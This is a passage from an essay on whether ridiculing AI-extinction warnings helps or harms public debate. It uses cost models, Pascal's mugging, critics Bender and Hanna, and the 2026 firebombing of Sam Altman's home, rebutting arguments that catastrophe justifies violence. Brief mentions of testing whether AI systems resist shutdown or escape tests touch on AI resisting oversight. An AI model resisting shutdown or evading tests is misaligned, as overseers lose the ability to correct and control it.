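Ridicule can contribute to two of the items on the list, though it is not listed itself. Jokes about the *Terminator* films strengthen the association with science fiction, and slogans such as the Pentagon's "Americanism, not effective altruism" make the subject partisan. In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote only that politicisation could happen "someday".

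Alarmism comes first on the list, though, and it is mostly the fault of people who give warnings. An advocate who accuses mockers of impairing the debate has to accept that exaggerated warnings can impair it too.

The category is also easy to misuse. A society that examined the danger carefully, found it tiny and did nothing would not have discourse impairment, but a frightened advocate might think it did. Critch and Krueger propose watching two things that could help tell the difference: whether AI researchers feel comfortable expressing their honest views to each other and to the public, and whether public opinion about the risk agrees with expert opinion. We can check both without knowing whether AI is dangerous.

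Nobody seems to check the first regularly. On the second, the polls and surveys don't show that ridicule has left the public calmer than the experts. Most Americans in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But the polls and the researchers' surveys asked different questions, and the researchers have no consensus to compare with the public's view.

Critch and Krueger suggested that discourse impairment was possible but did not try to measure it. They acknowledged that none of the 29 research directions they examined would help with it, and suggested that social scientists might be able to help.

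### When dismissing a warning does harm

A simple calculation shows what the hazard claim depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a warning has a 1 per cent chance of being true, that early attention would avert 10 per cent of the harm, and that the harm would be a loss of 1,000 units. The expected benefit of paying attention is

0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1

An inquiry into the warning is worth doing if it costs 0.5 and its expected benefit is 1. If ridicule makes the people in charge think the probability is only 0.1 per cent, the benefit appears to be 0.1, so they drop the inquiry and society loses an expected net gain of 0.5.

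In this model, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.5 per cent. Ridicule that lowers an official's estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent does no damage, because she will still order the inquiry. A lower estimate matters only if it falls below 0.5 per cent. Ridicule can also stop an inquiry without changing anyone's estimate. If a researcher expects the work to harm her reputation by the equivalent of another 0.6, the total burden is 1.1, which exceeds the expected benefit of 1. She may then work on something else, even though she still believes the chance is 1 per cent.

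Attention can frighten people, provoke bad laws or worse, but the model has so far counted only the cost of the inquiry. Suppose attention causes alarm that does 1 unit of harm whenever the warning is false, which is 99 per cent of the time. The expected harm from alarm is then 0.99 units. On average, attention now does 0.49 units more harm than good, so a joke that prevents it does some good.

| Probability that the warning is true | Cost of alarm if it is false | Benefit | Inquiry | Expected alarm | Net |
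|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 | about 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.49 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | +8.60 |

Much of the disagreement about whether ridicule is dangerous comes from disagreement about how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who accepts the researchers' median of 10 per cent would think attention to the risk worth having even if it caused a good deal of alarm. If someone thinks the probability is 1 per cent, the value of that attention depends on how much harm alarm does and whether experts can investigate without causing it.

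Researchers can study AI risk quietly up to a point. Engineers can test whether an AI system resists being shut down, and they can do this without publicly predicting that AI will kill people. But large-scale research needs funding, and legislators seldom fund work on a problem that worries nobody. Saying too little in public would also bring back the secrecy on Critch and Krueger's list.

### What laughter is worth as evidence

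A listener who hears people laugh at a warning might reasonably become more sceptical of it, since false warnings probably attract more laughter than true ones. How much more sceptical depends on how much more often people mock the false ones. Suppose that ten of 1,000 warnings are true, and that people mock 60 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. A mocked warning would then have about a 0.7 per cent chance of being true, compared with 1 per cent for all warnings.

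| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked | 6 | 891 | 897 |
| Not mocked | 4 | 99 | 103 |

Six of the 897 mocked warnings are true, or 0.67 per cent. Knowing that a warning was mocked therefore lowers the probability that it is true by only a third, from 1 per cent, and in the model without alarm an inquiry would still be worthwhile. To justify a fall to 0.1 per cent, people would have to mock false warnings about ten times as often as true ones, for example 90 per cent of false warnings and 9 per cent of true ones. Nobody has measured the real rates, but astronomers who remember people laughing about asteroids would probably doubt that the rate for true warnings is that low.

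If a second group laughs after reaching its own judgment, the probability falls further, to about 0.45 per cent, which is below the threshold for an inquiry. The second group's laughter does not change the probability if the group is only copying the first, and an investor who laughs because a pause would cost him money changes it very little.

### Scarce attention

The same table contains a good argument for ridicule. Suppose a government can investigate only 103 of the 1,000 warnings. If it chooses them at random, it can expect to find one true warning. If it chooses the 103 that nobody mocked, it will find four. Someone who has no time to read all 1,000 may therefore be right to skip the mocked ones.

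The government would also miss six of the ten true warnings. A quick reading by a few competent people would probably sort warnings better than ridicule does, and it would cost little compared with a full inquiry. Ridicule makes most sense as a filter for claims that nobody has had time to read. That hasn't described AI risk for years, since researchers, governments and several of the sceptics in this debate have examined it at length.

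Critics can still argue that extinction gets too much of the attention. The two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal think fear of extinction has "diverted time and attention" from the ways people might misuse AI. Their best example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which looked for ways AI could cause extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out nuclear war as one of those ways because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety.

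That is a good reason to study more than extinction, but it doesn't justify stopping the study of AI disasters, and they don't claim it does. In the cost model, a loss of 1,000 could also represent a war that leaves survivors. Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign of such a diversion among ordinary readers in their experiments.

### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics have good reason to distrust the cost model, because it can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless he is given five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he isn't, he can name a number of victims large enough to outweigh it. Anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by losses will have to pay. Yudkowsky called this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise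 Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

Haldar accuses AI-risk advocates of something very similar. He cites an estimate from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that 10^58 minds, including simulated ones, could live in the part of the universe we can reach, and asks what a billion sacrifices are compared with that. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^49 would be worth a billion lives today. Haldar calls this "guilt-laundering", because the future is so vast that any wrong done now seems negligible beside it. If we put a loss of 10^58 units into the cost model instead of 1,000, an inquiry is worthwhile at any probability above about 5 in 10^58, so no evidence against the warning could be strong enough to rule out an inquiry.

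Most AI-risk advocates don't need to argue from a tiny chance of losing a vast future. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 80 million. The objection to arguing from tiny chances does apply to anyone who concedes that the chance is one in a trillion and still wants AI risk to come before everything else because the future is so large. But the same reasoning would also give overwhelming importance to the tiny chance that stopping AI would doom us, for example by depriving us of a cure for some future plague.

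Most of us would laugh at Pascal's mugger without being able to find the flaw in his reasoning, and we would be right to keep our money. Laughter can be a sensible response to an argument whose conclusion is absurd. But a listener could also state the rule she is following, such as ignoring probabilities below one in a million or limiting how much any outcome can count. Although philosophers have found problems with both rules, an advocate who knows her rule knows what would change her mind. If he shows that the risk is one in a hundred, she has to listen under the first rule, whereas if she only laughs, she can dismiss that risk as easily as one in a trillion.

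### Ridicule as praxis

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna defend ridicule for a different reason, which is that they think it protects people from the powerful. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender names "ridicule as praxis" as one antidote to hype, along with solidarity, labour movements and human connection. Praxis is action guided by a theory, and their theory is that companies sell AI by making it seem like a mind and people afraid of being left behind. In their view, a joke makes the product look ordinary again. In This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, one of the pair compares this to pointing out that the emperor has no clothes, and calls the technology "mid", slang for mediocre.

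The comparison to Andersen's story is better than it first appears. Everyone in the story can see that the emperor is naked, but each person keeps quiet for fear of seeming stupid, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance. Bender says that many people feel isolated at work because everyone around them is "completely gaga" about AI, and that her podcast and book help them find each other. So ridicule can encourage people to speak up as well as silence them. It also costs little, which matters when critics face companies with large advertising budgets.

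Bender and Hanna offer more than jokes. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Bender suggested that anyone can ask what goes into an automated system, what comes out, and whether the input could be enough to produce the output. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal, because that isn't a fact about faces. She would also ask who built the system, how they tested it, who benefits, and what people can do if it harms them. These questions would be just as useful without any jokes, though a company that can't answer them deserves some mockery. The publisher's description of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* is more dismissive. It answers "LOL" to the question of whether AI will replace all our jobs, even those of doctors and teachers.

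This is a strong defence of laughing at AI companies. It applies to AI-risk advocates only if they are on the companies' side, and Bender argues that in effect they are. In her view, boosters and doomers both hold that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only in whether it will save us or kill us. But people don't campaign to stop something they consider inevitable, so advocates who want a pause can't hold that belief. Bender tells listeners to reject talk of inevitability because "the future is not written", and a pause campaigner could say the same.

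Hanna adds that many boosters and doomers are the same people, citing the lead author of *AI 2027*, who she says works at OpenAI. That author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024, the year before the forecast appeared, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. The two groups do overlap, but he is a poor example of it.

In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) play clips of Bernie Sanders's livestream and interrupt them, showing ridicule as praxis at its best and worst. They make fun of the way Max Tegmark blows into his microphone, which has nothing to do with AI. When Tegmark says that he and his three-year-old son did an "experiment" by going to the zoo to see whether the smartest species was in the cages, Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher, protests that this is not an experiment. The joke makes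 a fair point, because Tegmark was offering an analogy as if it were evidence. Bender adds that viruses and bacteria can kill us, so intelligence does not decide which species dominates. That is a good objection to Tegmark's analogy, but it should not reassure anyone worried about AI, because it means that a machine could be dangerous without being smarter than us.

Maréchal also objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She says that people have built and tested nuclear weapons, and nobody talks about the bombs as if they made decisions, whereas talk of runaway AI hides the people who build and profit from it. Hanna similarly argues that Krueger should have focused on the people who connect unreliable software to critical systems. Advocates ought to name those people more often. But Krueger was talking about whether the people responsible for a system can control it, and knowing who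 they are doesn't show that they can.

Bender objects to an international AI treaty because it would have to limit private companies, whereas in nuclear treaties governments promised each other to limit their own weapons. Governments have made treaties that limit private companies before. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that private firms manufactured, and inspectors visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

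The episode contains real arguments, several of which an advocate should answer, but it also contains enough jokes that listeners can skip those arguments if they prefer.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who is accused of attempted murder. According to court records cited in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, he had gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that named technology leaders and called for violence. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, report that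 his writings referred to AI and "our impending extinction". Their headline calls him an "AI doomer", a label also used for Geoffrey Hinton.

He has pleaded not guilty, and the state charges carry a possible sentence of 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyers told reporters that he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Three months after the attack, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports, so no court had weighed the evidence by then.

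Within days, people were arguing about whether AI-risk advocates were to blame. Moreno-Gama had joined the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Shapira, a PauseAI member, recalls that Moreno-Gama once wrote something like "I might take matters into my own hands", and that other members firmly told him the group didn't do that. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Altman said fear of AI was justified but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

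The newsletter Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accepts that the groups sincerely condemned the violence but argues that their ideas have "no logical ceiling on justified action". It says many of them are utilitarians who believe that a greater harm justifies a more extreme response. If AI really could kill everyone, and petitions and politics fail, it argues, that reasoning would rule out no response as too extreme.

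There are two answers to the argument that the danger of AI justifies violence. The first is that even for a utilitarian, violence is justified only if it makes the catastrophe less likely, and killing one executive would not. His company and its rivals would carry on, and the public would stop listening to anyone who shared the killer's fears. But this answer depends on the facts, which a desperate person may judge badly. The second, simpler answer is that murder is wrong even in a good cause. Advocates can hold this view and still believe that AI is dangerous, and most people who believe that aren't strict utilitarians.

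By the Dossier's argument, too many other people would also be at fault. Anyone who warns of nuclear war or a deadly pandemic describes a harm so large that, by the same reasoning, there is no limit to what it could justify, yet we don't usually conclude that they should keep quiet.

Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes is harder to defend as communication. Shapira describes how the investor Marc Andreessen seized on the word "airstrikes" in 2023 as proof that the movement had turned violent. Shapira replies that Yudkowsky was discussing how governments should enforce a treaty, and that every treaty needs some response to those who break it. After the attack, Shapira debated this with Steven Balik, an investor who insisted that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing" and called him an "esoterrorist", though Balik also thought Yudkowsky was "full of hot air more than anything". Shapira is right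 about what the article proposed, and a state enforcing a treaty is very different from a man with a petrol bomb. But an unstable reader might remember the airstrikes and forget the treaty, which Techdirt's joke also left out.

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes a broader argument, aimed mainly at technology executives. People who expect the end of the world may tolerate more risk and accept more extreme actions, and Abrams points to the Islamic State and violent white supremacists as movements that have used such expectations. The article also discusses the Zizians and cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans believed that "we are living in the end times".

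That poll is also a reason for doubt. It implies that about 100 million American adults expect the end of the world, and almost none of them attack anybody, so the belief alone hardly predicts violence. Yet even a message that drives only one listener in 100 million to violence could get someone killed. Abrams asks for warnings based on "facts and not fear". Advocates can do a good deal to meet that request without hiding what they believe. They can leave out talk of murderers, explain their reasons and uncertainty, and tell frightened people what they can lawfully do. The last may matter most, because hopelessness seems more likely than worry to lead to violence.

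The attack on the gate was serious on its own, but The Dossier treated the fire as part of a "new wave" of violence because someone fired a shot outside Altman's home two days later. The Next Web (2026) says the two incidents involved unrelated parties, and police arrested the two suspects in the shooting for negligently firing a gun.

The risk of violence is a weak argument for ridiculing AI-risk advocates. A joke about doomers might stop a casual reader from becoming worried, but someone already planning an attack would be more likely to take it as proof that nobody will listen.

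### Fear, coercion and crying wolf

Violence is rare, but warnings of extinction can make ordinary people miserable. Abrams describes the trailer for a 2026 documentary in which someone says that people who work on AI risk don't expect their children to reach high school. A parent who believed that could suffer a good deal and could do little about the danger. Nobody seems to have measured how much distress such warnings cause. If it is large, it should be counted among the harms of alarm, even when the warning is true. Counting it in every case changes the result of the earlier calculation only from −0.49 to −0.50. Advocates could reduce the distress by taking their more speculative fears to people who can investigate them. But citizens have a right to know about a danger that their government is considering, and some will be frightened however gently they learn of it.

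Bad laws could do more harm than distress does. Haldar describes how a ban on advanced AI might expand. To enforce it, governments would have to inspect every data centre and require chips that report what their owners are doing with them. People might then train AI on ordinary processors, so the authorities would have to police all computing and forbid encryption. Next they would watch chip factories and look for suspicious use of electricity. Finally, the new enforcement agency would look for other dangerous technologies to suppress.

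The early steps are more plausible than the later ones. Training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could begin with a small number of very large sites and ignore personal computers. Haldar would be right to reply that methods improve. If people became able to train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, a ban would become either useless or very intrusive. Advocates of a ban should say in advance which of these they would accept.

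His examples of how to handle danger are less libertarian than he thinks. He praises the world's control of nuclear weapons, but that includes international inspectors who visit nuclear plants and count the fuel. He also praises the 1975 Asilomar conference, where he says biologists agreed on rules for combining the DNA of different organisms without involving the government. But the biologists had already voluntarily paused some of their experiments, which is roughly what the open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to do, and in 1976 the American government issued its own guidelines for the research it funded.

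A false alarm can also make people ignore a true one. Critch and Krueger cite the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz on this "cry wolf" effect. As an invented example, if each false alarm made a fifth of the remaining audience stop listening, about a third of the original audience would be left after five. Advocates who announce dates for the end of the world damage credibility that others may need, and mockery is a fair penalty for those who do it carelessly. The fear of looking foolish later may also usefully restrain people making forecasts.

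Ridicule could filter out careless warnings only if it fell more heavily on them than on careful ones. The label "doomer" is poorly suited to this, because people apply it both to someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and to someone who puts it at 99. Ridicule could even make the debate more alarmist. Cautious researchers have the most to lose from being laughed at, so they may be the first to leave. Those who remain would be bolder and more alarming on average, which would give the mockers better material and drive away more of the cautious. Alarmism and ridicule could therefore reinforce each other, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

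The story of the boy who cried wolf is also misleading about probabilities, because the boy claimed that a wolf was there rather than that one might come. Someone who warns of a 10 per cent chance of a wolf on each of a hundred nights should expect no wolf on about ninety of them, even if her estimates are perfect. Villagers who stop listening after the first few quiet nights will ignore her on most of the ten or so nights when a wolf comes. Nobody can keep a record of how often warnings of human extinction come true, but AI-risk advocates and sceptics can both keep one for smaller predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year or how often they will escape a test.
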